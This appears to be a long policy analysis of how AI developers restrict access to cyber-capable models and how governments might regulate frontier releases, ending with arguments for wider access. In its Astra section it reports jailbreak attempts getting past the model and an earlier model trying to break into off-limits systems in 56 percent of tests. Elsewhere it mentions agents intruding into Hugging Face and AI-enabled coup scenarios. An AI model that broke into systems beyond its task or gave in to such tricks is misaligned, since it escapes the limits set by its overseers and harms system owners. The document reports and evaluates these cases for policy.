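OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, its biology model, but the argument for a head start is harder to make in biology. A software company can write a patch and send it to millions of machines within days, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop, and people have to be willing to take it. Restricting a biology model therefore does more to limit misuse than to give defenders time. Anthropic also treats the two fields separately, and its biology safeguards still apply to users it has approved for security work.

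### A hospital, a security firm and an anonymous user

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak guide for customers set out the rules in force in late 2026, which show how these programmes affect particular users.

| Applicant | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital network | Defense Access: incident response, malware analysis and checking of flaws, with no default limit on users | Daybreak Blue: fewer refusals on several models, but not on the strongest |
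| Firm that tests clients' defences | Red Team Access: authorised simulated attacks, for up to 75 people | Daybreak Red: specialised security models, and fewer refusals on the strongest general ones |
| Anonymous user | Public models with standard safeguards | Public models with standard safeguards |

The hospital has to show that it is a real organisation, describe its security work and declare that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys every week. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The hospital may not need to apply, because the public models can already review code and fix known problems, and its security supplier may run Mythos in the background. The hospital would probably not qualify for the top tier, Specialized Access. Anthropic limits that tier to 25 people per organisation, intends it for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank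 transfers, and reviews each application with the US government.

The testing firm needs better evidence. One recognised credential is enough, such as a professional accreditation or credit for finding a recently catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without one must have existed for at least a year, employ two certified testers, show proof of recent work and run background checks on its staff. Even after approval, the firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients, who usually receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

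Anonymous users cannot join either programme. Anthropic asks individuals for government photo identification and sometimes a live selfie, and OpenAI requires proof of identity, a paid account and a physical security key. Individuals who provide these can apply for Defense Access or Blue, but not for the higher tiers. The identity checks keep out some criminals, but also honest researchers who have good reason not to give an American company their name.

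### The staged release of Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had a model, Astra, that was more dangerous than any it had yet given to defenders. Under the company's safety rules, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level when it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August. Axios reported that the company had voluntarily told the White House it planned to delay the release.

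Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. When the monitoring raises its most serious kind of alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimated that the monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored, a substantial amount for a firm short of time and chips.

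By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model, leaving external filters and account monitoring to catch it. OpenAI also tested whether the models would try to break into off-limits systems when their assigned task was very hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra tried in none.

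Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of Daybreak organisations first, and Axios reported that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would follow "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explained that businesses came first so that they could address vulnerabilities. A few days is very little time to do that. The delay for particular functions was more meaningful, because the general version refuses to build working demonstrations of attacks and OpenAI first gave advanced security functions to a small group of testers.

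OpenAI had said that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. In November it was still working on this, and only Red members got fewer refusals from Astra. The hospital in the example above therefore had the same version of OpenAI's strongest model as any other paying customer. OpenAI had limited access to the dangerous functions, as it promised, but most of the defenders it had verified were still waiting for it.

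### Defenders who are left out

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most one for every thousand that would need the tools. Schools, clinics and small utilities are attractive targets with little money for security. Supporters of differential access concede that tiered access can widen the gap between them and richer organisations.

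The best reply is that most of these organisations depend on software that someone else writes. If Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, the patch can reach customers everywhere, including in countries with no member of the programme. This is a good reason to start with large software makers, but doing so does less for a clinic that installs patches late, has badly configured equipment or relies on a small supplier outside the programme.

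Developers have also offered money. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* describes a global initiative that gives priority to groups such as local governments, community banks and water systems, and includes training and technical help. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. The training may be more useful than the credits, because a small utility can't do much with a list of flaws if it has nobody to fix them. No applicant is guaranteed any of this support, as OpenAI's form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, makes clear.

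Poorer and smaller countries are in a weaker position. Anthropic says it intends to extend Glasswing's geographical reach much further, but prioritising by the number of people an attack could affect favours large markets. An electricity grid serving five million people would rank low even if its country depended on it completely. Giving each country's national cyber response team a place would be one fairly cheap remedy.

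### Members' commercial advantage

Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Competitors outside the programme had no access to a model that could find flaws their own staff had missed. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and observed that selective access lets AI companies keep dangerous tools away from attackers while still earning money from them.

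Anthropic partly addressed this by asking partners to share what they learned and by widening access. Its October rules also list the evidence a testing firm needs, so competitors can see how to qualify. The members' advantage should shrink as more firms do so, and a temporary advantage may be acceptable if it means widely used software is fixed quickly.

The developers' own advantage may last longer. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which could run scans on Mythos 5 from 21 August. At that time, the company described the same integration for its partners' tools as "coming soon". Anthropic also decides which outside products may use the model, and does not yet accept applications for products that let customers instruct the model directly. OpenAI also admits security vendors through a partner programme. Both companies have safety reasons for this control, but they may compete with the firms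 whose products they approve. Supporters of differential access acknowledge the antitrust problem and have largely left it to others to solve.

### When vetting fails

An applicant can lie, an approved employee can turn criminal, and an attacker can steal a member's password. Membership also makes an organisation a more attractive target. If each member independently had a 1 percent chance of letting an attacker use its access in a given year, the chance of at least one such failure that year would be about 39 percent with 50 members and about 87 percent with 200. The real risk is unknown and surely differs between members, but some failures are likely in a programme that keeps growing.

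The safeguards are designed to limit the damage an intruder could do. The model stays on the developer's servers, so an intruder gets no copy of it, and the developer can cut off the account. Physical keys, monitoring and limits on the number of users reduce the damage further. Some of the protection depends on trust, though, because Anthropic asks organisations to attest to many of their security controls.

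Monitoring how defenders use a model can expose sensitive information. Their questions can reveal exactly where their systems are weak, and some organisations have a legal duty to keep customer data private. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain data, though it exempts some, and is preparing a system that would let eligible organisations store the records themselves. Developers also have a commercial reason to monitor less closely than their rivals, since customers may prefer the company that asks for less data.

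### A company that chooses alone

OpenAI has promised objective criteria in response to the charge that AI companies decide who may defend themselves. Its current rules only partly meet that standard. The company considers identity and intended use, but also an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's lists of evidence are more precise, but it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants it rejects must wait seven days to reapply. Neither company's published rules mention an independent appeal.

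Anthropic suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. This would address the conflict of interest more directly than better criteria would, because even a fair rule is hard to trust when the company applying it also sells the product. An outside body could also accredit a firm once on behalf of all developers, so the firm wouldn't have to prove its honesty to each one.

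The US government has already limited Anthropic's choice. The White House objected to enlarging the Mythos preview, and the government later directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When officials allowed Mythos 5 to return, access was restored for "a set of US organizations", according to the announcement listed on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

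## The case for a public authority over release

No US law puts anyone outside an AI company in charge of deciding whether a frontier model is ready for release. In 2026 the White House decided case by case, using executive orders and export-control directives. The Washington think tank Third Way described this as ad hoc governance in *Check Before Launch*. It wants mandatory vetting of frontier models before release, as with cars and medicines. Two leading developers and several members of Congress have also proposed systems of outside testing. The proposals differ on who should do the testing and whether anyone but the developer should be able to stop a release.

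### Why a developer should not judge alone

A developer collects the revenue from a release, but other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a release would earn a company $2 billion and be worth another $1 billion to its customers, but would have a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, which exceeds the $3 billion benefit, so society would be better off without the release. But the company cannot lose more than it owns. If it is worth $100 billion, its expected loss is only $1 billion, half of what it stands to earn.

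Good managers might hold back a system voluntarily, but rivals could then take their customers. A rule that binds every large developer removes much of this disadvantage, which may be why some people in the industry want the government involved. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development.

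Outsiders also have few ways to check a company's judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from assessors they have chosen. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders that neither lawmakers nor the public could know whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments. They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

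Governments have some knowledge that companies lack, including classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives this as a reason for a federal role. In a commentary of the same name, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology replied that the government still lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' talent. Khan added that officials would need new clearances and data-sharing arrangements before they could use their classified knowledge to evaluate models. Judging a release well therefore probably requires both governments and developers.

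OpenAI also argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single lab should choose the pace of AI development. This argument applies even to careful companies, because they may accept either more risk or less risk than the public would.

### Anthropic's framework and OpenAI's blueprint

Anthropic had supported state laws that require developers to publish their safety practices, but by June 2026 it thought AI was advancing too fast for transparency to be enough (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposed rules for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

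Developers would test their own models for these risks and publish a risk report at least every six months. They would also have to engage a qualified outside evaluator, who would examine their most capable models, read the unredacted report and publish a review. A government agency could then act on any of four findings:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
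- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further covered models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use.

Anthropic offered several versions of the blocking power. One would require the agency to go to court, and another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second would give the evaluator a great deal of power, since the agency could block a model for being dangerous only if the evaluator or the developer had found it dangerous. The framework also asks for outside review regularly rather than at each launch, so a dangerous model could be in use for some time before an evaluator reports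 on it.

Anthropic's later draft bill sets a higher bar for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals. The framework suggested that governments could start with a lighter approach, but it did not say a risk had to be imminent.

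OpenAI's blueprint, published eight days before Anthropic's framework, would require a government test but let the developer decide whether to release the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and equipment. It would examine their capabilities and safeguards, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

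Khan concluded that this requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. Under the deadline, a developer has no reason to help an overworked agency finish on time. OpenAI wanted to avoid a single gatekeeper and to protect iterative deployment. Published warnings might restrain a company that cares about its reputation, but they would do less to restrain one that is short of money or behind its competitors. Strong liability rules would help, since a company that ignored a government warning would have to explain itself in court after an accident. However, Khan noted that the blueprint includes liability only as a general principle.

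The blueprint is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own argument that no single lab should set the pace, since each lab would still decide when to release its systems. OpenAI's October call for immediate safeguards brought its position somewhat closer to that of its critics.

### Building the capacity first

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments prepare to regulate without yet regulating much. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody can predict how, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that building competent institutions takes years. If all four are true, governments should avoid heavy rules for now but immediately start hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers.

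The proposal is "radical" in its budget, since Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount on this preparation. They argue that the stakes justify paying for a measure even if it has a 95 percent chance of being wasted. They are much more careful about harming innovation.

They reject leaving everything to the market because almost nobody would take that view of nuclear weapons, and because a government that waits too long may panic and regulate badly. They also reject writing detailed rules in advance, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. One of their examples is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They present this as an objection to anticipatory governance, but they mean a narrow version in which regulators predict harms and legislate against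 them. Their own proposal is a kind of anticipatory governance in the broader sense of preparing institutions early.

The hard part is knowing when to stop preparing and act. Winter and Bullock want regulation when the need becomes clear, but people may disagree about whether it is clear until after a disaster. Better information would help, and so would an emergency power written into law beforehand.

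Bullock's later views suggest that he thinks so too. In July 2026, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, supported a draft federal law on condition that Congress fix its sweeping override of state AI laws. After its sponsors narrowed that override, he called the new version, the FRONTIER Act, "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to the announcement on Capitol Releases. The bill mainly provides for gathering information and holds stronger powers in reserve, so his support is less of a reversal than it may seem.

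### Three proposals before Congress

By 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July bill, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), relied on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours,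 and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The July bill defined catastrophe as a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It treated safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. It is odd to give a private verifier that judgment, because testing can show how much a model helps a bomb-maker, but weighing that against faster medical research is a political choice.

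Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Jacobs argued for the bill on the grounds that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

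| Proposal | Who examines the model or its safeguards | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an outside evaluator | A government agency, perhaps only through a court |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Only the developer |
| Radical optionality | Government experts, once hired | Nobody yet, but the legal powers are ready |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
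| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The government, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary |

The penalties vary as much as the powers. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for one violation that lasted a year. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day. IAPP's *A View from DC* compared the $1 million daily figure, which was already in the June draft, with state laws that cap the total at $1 million to $3 million. Anthropic would tie fines to global revenue and raise them for repeat offences, so that they still hurt a company that has grown tenfold. The SAFE AI Act combines civil penalties with liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties. Its sponsors seem to have in mind cases like the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's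 agents. OpenAI's blueprint calls for "enforceable consequences" but does not specify any.

### Which models the rules would cover

Lawmakers usually start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. For language models, a common rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens needs about 10²⁵ operations. Roughly tripling both numbers brings the total close to 10²⁶.

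Compute is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and more of it has generally produced more capable models. Revenue and spending thresholds are meant to spare small firms. Anthropic's proposal would cover a developer only if it trains models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

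The July FRONTIER Act started at 10²⁶ and added duties as companies got bigger:

| Developer | Test, beyond training a model above 10²⁶ | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A published safety framework and annual audits |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

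The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, already used the 10²⁶ figure and would have had the Commerce Secretary recommend changes to its definition at least every two years. Since then, developers have learned to get much more capability out of each operation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

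Anthropic's threshold would cover a hypothetical Claude model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and was among the best in the world, because Anthropic easily passes the size tests. The July FRONTIER Act would not count that model as a frontier model. If Anthropic had trained another model above 10²⁶ operations, it would still have company-wide duties such as the audit. But it would not have to publish a transparency report on the smaller model, and the Commerce Secretary could not use the emergency power against it. Officials would have to rely on improvised orders like those they used in 2026.

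The July bill would have made this hard to fix. It authorised the new regulator to increase the thresholds but did not mention lowering them. That makes sense if the main worry is burdening too many companies as computing gets cheaper, but better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds.

A 10²⁵ threshold would work better, though perhaps not for long. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model as capable as the one in the example would need less than 10²⁵ operations after about 20 months. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, this would take one year. The newest models may stay above the threshold because developers keep spending more, even as models that match today's best fall below it. Distillation from a stronger model also reduces the compute a developer needs. Anthropic concedes that the compute needed for dangerous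 models may fall and that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense.

Lowering the compute threshold would cover more developers. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million and one of 10²⁶ about $140 million, not counting staff, experiments or failed runs. Many companies and some governments could afford the smaller run. A test of company size would exempt most small companies, but also a start-up with little revenue that spends $900 million a year, however dangerous its model. Covering too many models from large companies does less harm, because Anthropic's proposal would require a new system card only if a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards.

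A capability threshold would be tied directly to the danger, and the executive order of June 2026 already uses a classified one for cyber skills. However, a regulator has to test a model to know whether it exceeds the threshold. The best arrangement is probably to use low compute and spending thresholds to decide who must run a short set of tests, and to base the heavier duties on the results. Regulators would also need to see developers' records. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high, so an outsider relying on them could easily misjudge whether a model exceeds a compute threshold.

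### Whether the rules would protect large companies

Large companies may benefit from rules they help to write. Khan compared audits and pre-release tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. She also warned that a regulator that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company involved. A commentary from Fudan University suggests that an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, advertised to investors that the company had complied early.

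Supporters reply that the rules would apply only to companies with a lot of money. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defended the FRONTIER Act's spending tests, saying they would let smaller innovators spend their time building technology instead of doing unnecessary paperwork. This is a fairly good answer to the worry about cost, but it means accepting that a small company's dangerous model may not be covered.

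Capture of the testers is harder to prevent. Anthropic's draft bill would let labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny. A developer could then not withhold a fee after a bad report, but it could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. Anthropic's own framework calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. It also suggests paying them from a common fund. Congress could adopt both ideas at little cost to developers.

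### Delay

A slow review can do harm, particularly if hospitals or software makers need the model to defend themselves. OpenAI's blueprint addresses this by allowing release when the review deadline passes, while a licensing system such as MONITOR's withholds the model until someone approves it. An agency could avoid choosing between the two by staging the release, letting a limited group use the model under close monitoring while the agency finishes its tests.

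Legislation may be too slow. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. Anthropic estimates that rivals would need less than 18 months to match Mythos Preview.

Replacing state laws too early would make the wait for federal testing more dangerous. California's law is already in force, and Khan warned that if Congress overrode state laws before CAISI's tests existed, neither the state nor the federal system would work in the meantime. Anthropic proposed that Congress override state laws only after passing a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and only for the specific functions that law covers.

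### Whether anyone can do the tests

Third Way put CAISI's budget at $15 million, too little to assess frontier models systematically. By the rough figures above, that would pay for about one training run of 10²⁵ operations. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made a similar complaint about the July bill.

Some people would rather rely on private verifiers. Policy Gradients argued that licensing them would draw on the industry's specialists and let standards change with the technology. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues against paying CAISI to run tests that do not exist yet. But private verifiers don't have those tests either. Khan found no agreed method for measuring loss of control or self-improving AI, and pointed out that with only about five frontier labs, a government team might be faster and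 more independent than a new private industry.

The lack of good tests is a strong argument for starting work on them now. It does little to justify leaving the release decision to developers, who don't have good tests either, but it does limit what a regulator can honestly certify. A test may show that a model can build a working cyberattack, but a pass on a poor test for loss of control might only give people false confidence.

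### Political use of the power to block

A government with the power to stop dangerous models can also use it to block a company it dislikes, delay a critic's product, hurry a friend's through, or demand changes unrelated to safety. This worry is realistic because the US government had considerable influence over releases in 2026 even without a licensing law. The Center for American Progress describes how OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released the model widely only after the administration approved it.

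Politics would therefore influence release decisions even without a law, and a well-written law could limit that influence. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there, and the company could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. The bill would also stop federal officials from using any other power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic wants to add a rule requiring the agency to treat equally capable models alike.

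These protections have drawbacks. If an agency can act only on an outside evaluator's findings, it cannot easily use the secret intelligence that was one of the main reasons for involving the government. Requiring an imminent risk makes abuse harder, but also makes it hard to act early, when a pause would do the most good. Acting early matters most for open-weight models, because a government cannot recall them after release.

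## The case for spreading access widely

Vetting programmes and licensing laws leave the most capable AI with a small number of companies and officials, at least for a while. People who favour wide access think this is dangerous in itself. Some fear that whoever holds the strongest systems could use them to dominate everyone else. Others object that the benefits of AI will go mainly to rich people and rich countries. Still others think a society protects itself better when many people can use a technology than when a few guard it. These arguments support different policies.

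### How exclusive access could become power

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers to obey, civil servants to keep working, and enough of the public to go along. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), writing for the research organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check on power by doing the work itself. They mean systems well beyond the AI of 2025, able to surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

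Access policy is most directly relevant to scenarios in which a few people have exclusive use of AI systems far stronger than anyone else's. They could use these systems to design autonomous weapons without human engineers who might alert the public, or to hack military robots already in service. Controlling part of an army might be enough to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop other forces from intervening.

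Davidson and colleagues give several reasons to expect such concentration. Training costs are rising, so fewer organisations can afford to compete. The first developer to automate AI research might pull far ahead, and a government might merge the leading projects for security reasons. Access could also narrow inside a company. As models get more dangerous, the company might restrict its own staff's access, while a chief executive or head of state demands an exception. And once AI can do AI research, the company no longer has to give human researchers access to its best models.

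If everyone had these capabilities, different groups could keep one another in check. But publishing a system that designs weapons would also help terrorists, so Davidson and colleagues match access to the capability:

| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing development and use |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, and others later |
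| AI research | Employees and auditors, so that nobody can build in a secret loyalty that the others are unable to detect |
| Strategy | Usually everyone; if that is too disruptive, still staff, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

On this view, the worst case is for only one party to have access to a powerful AI system. Giving nobody access is safe only if nobody can get around the safeguards, because the first person to do so would be the only one with access. The argument is therefore compatible with giving defenders early access to hacking tools, and sharing access among about 200 Glasswing members is much better than giving it to a single user. However, one company controls all of those members' access and can narrow or withdraw it.

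No coup of this kind has happened, and Davidson and colleagues do not say how many leaders would attempt one. Their forecast about access has held up fairly well. In April 2025 they predicted that developers would withhold advanced hacking capabilities from the public for safety reasons, and Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos Preview a year later. They also expected the number of frontier projects to shrink, but this is less clearly happening, as Fatima Faisal Khan still counted about five frontier labs in 2026.

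Some of the people who hold this power say they want to spread it. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June 2026 that concentrated power makes societies fragile. In August Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called for distributing superintelligence widely and letting every person direct it. Goodman (2026) replied in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that this will never happen if a few companies monopolise the computing power that AI needs. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together reportedly own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Meta is trying to catch up. A company can share its models and still keep much of its power if it controls the computers needed to run them.

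### Fairness between people and between countries

Unequal access can do harm even if nobody is trying to seize power. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, worries that justice and opportunity will go to those with the largest AI budgets. His first example is the courts, where tenants usually face their landlords' lawyers without one of their own. In deportation cases, having a lawyer lowers the chance of removal by 35 percentage points. Frazier expects the imbalance to get worse if large law firms have powerful AI and their opponents have none.

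His figures show how much unequal help mattered before AI, but not how AI will change that. A good free model might help a tenant who could never afford a lawyer more than it helps a landlord who already has one. The result depends partly on how much better the paid models are and how much people use AI. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* reports that the typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as the typical user. Some of that difference comes from interest or skill, so free accounts alone would not remove it.

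Between countries, the gap starts with basic infrastructure. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, many of them without the computers and reliable internet connections that AI requires. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites analyses in which AI benefits rich countries more, or sooner. It also describes a concern about self-determination, since a few rich countries and China do most AI development and everyone else may come to depend on systems over which they have little influence.

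Markets may solve part of this problem on their own. People in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude by early 2025, and Dennis and colleagues accept that efforts to share the benefits could prove redundant. This argument is stronger for economic growth than for self-determination, because a country that rents all its AI from American firms has no control over the service. When the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 in 2026, a set of American organisations got it back, and foreign users had no say in the decision.

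### Restriction as a brittle defence

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think restriction also works badly as a safety measure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they contrast nonproliferation with resilience. Nonproliferation limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, through licences, export controls or bans on open weights. Resilience means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong, whoever causes it. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread gradually, as electricity did, and to remain under human control.

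Their first argument against nonproliferation is that it is hard to enforce. Many organisations publish their code and training methods, and the cost of training a model of a given quality keeps falling. Criminals can ignore licensing rules. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would therefore need harsher measures every year and close co-operation from other governments.

Restricting access would have drawbacks even if it succeeded. If most applications relied on the same few models, a single flaw could expose all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers that ran Microsoft Windows. Only researchers inside a few companies would have the deep access that safety work needs. And if the weights leaked, a society that had relied on keeping them secret would have few other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather protect the places where attacks do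 damage.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) develops the point. To guard against biological weapons, for example, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. For cyberattacks, the paper cites automated tools that have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download many of these tools, and defenders came to use them routinely.

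Kapoor and Narayanan also compare AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium, and argue that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. That claim is too strong for training new frontier models, which takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, most of them owned by a few companies. It is more convincing for copying or running an existing model.

They concede that the change will not be smooth. In the internet's early years, attackers briefly had a large advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Schools, hospitals and power grids face a real risk now, so restricting access might help in the short run. They say governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, funding and many agencies working together, whereas a president can restrict a company by order. Their preferred policy therefore depends on competent, patient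 government, which they think the United States often lacks.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the premise that advanced AI will spread slowly and predicts a profound jump in capabilities. If that is right, people may have too little time to build the defences that resilience relies on.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the disagreement is unlikely to go away, so they sort policies by whether they would help on both views. Early-warning systems, whistleblower protections and accident reporting would. Open models and more competition would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. This advice is sensible for subsidies or hosted services, which a government can stop, but it fits open weights poorly because their release can't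 be undone.

### What the proposals would share, and who would pay

"Access" can mean the use of a finished service, the computing power to run one, the model's weights, a share of the money, or a say in decisions. The main proposals differ in which of these they offer. Several are vague about who would pay, so some of the payers given below are those who would probably pay.

| Proposal | What people would get | Who would probably pay |
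|---|---|---|
| Right to AI | Use of basic AI tools, and training | Developers for free services; governments for training and infrastructure |
| Universal basic compute | Computing power to use, sell or give away | The owners of the chips, or taxpayers |
| Digital public goods | Openly licensed models, software and data | Governments, development banks and donors |
| International benefit sharing | Computing power, use of models, or money | Governments and companies in leading AI countries |
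| Joint development by middle powers | Weights, and decisions about them | The member governments |
| Tiered release of open weights | Weights of models that pass safety tests | Developers for training and tests; governments for outside evaluators |

#### The Right to AI

Chris Lehane, then OpenAI's head of policy, compared AI to electricity and clean water. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Lehane (2025) wanted useful tools to be widely available for free, schools and employers to teach people how to use them, and users to be able to switch providers and take their data with them. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* (April 2026) narrows these proposals to affordable, widespread availability and training.

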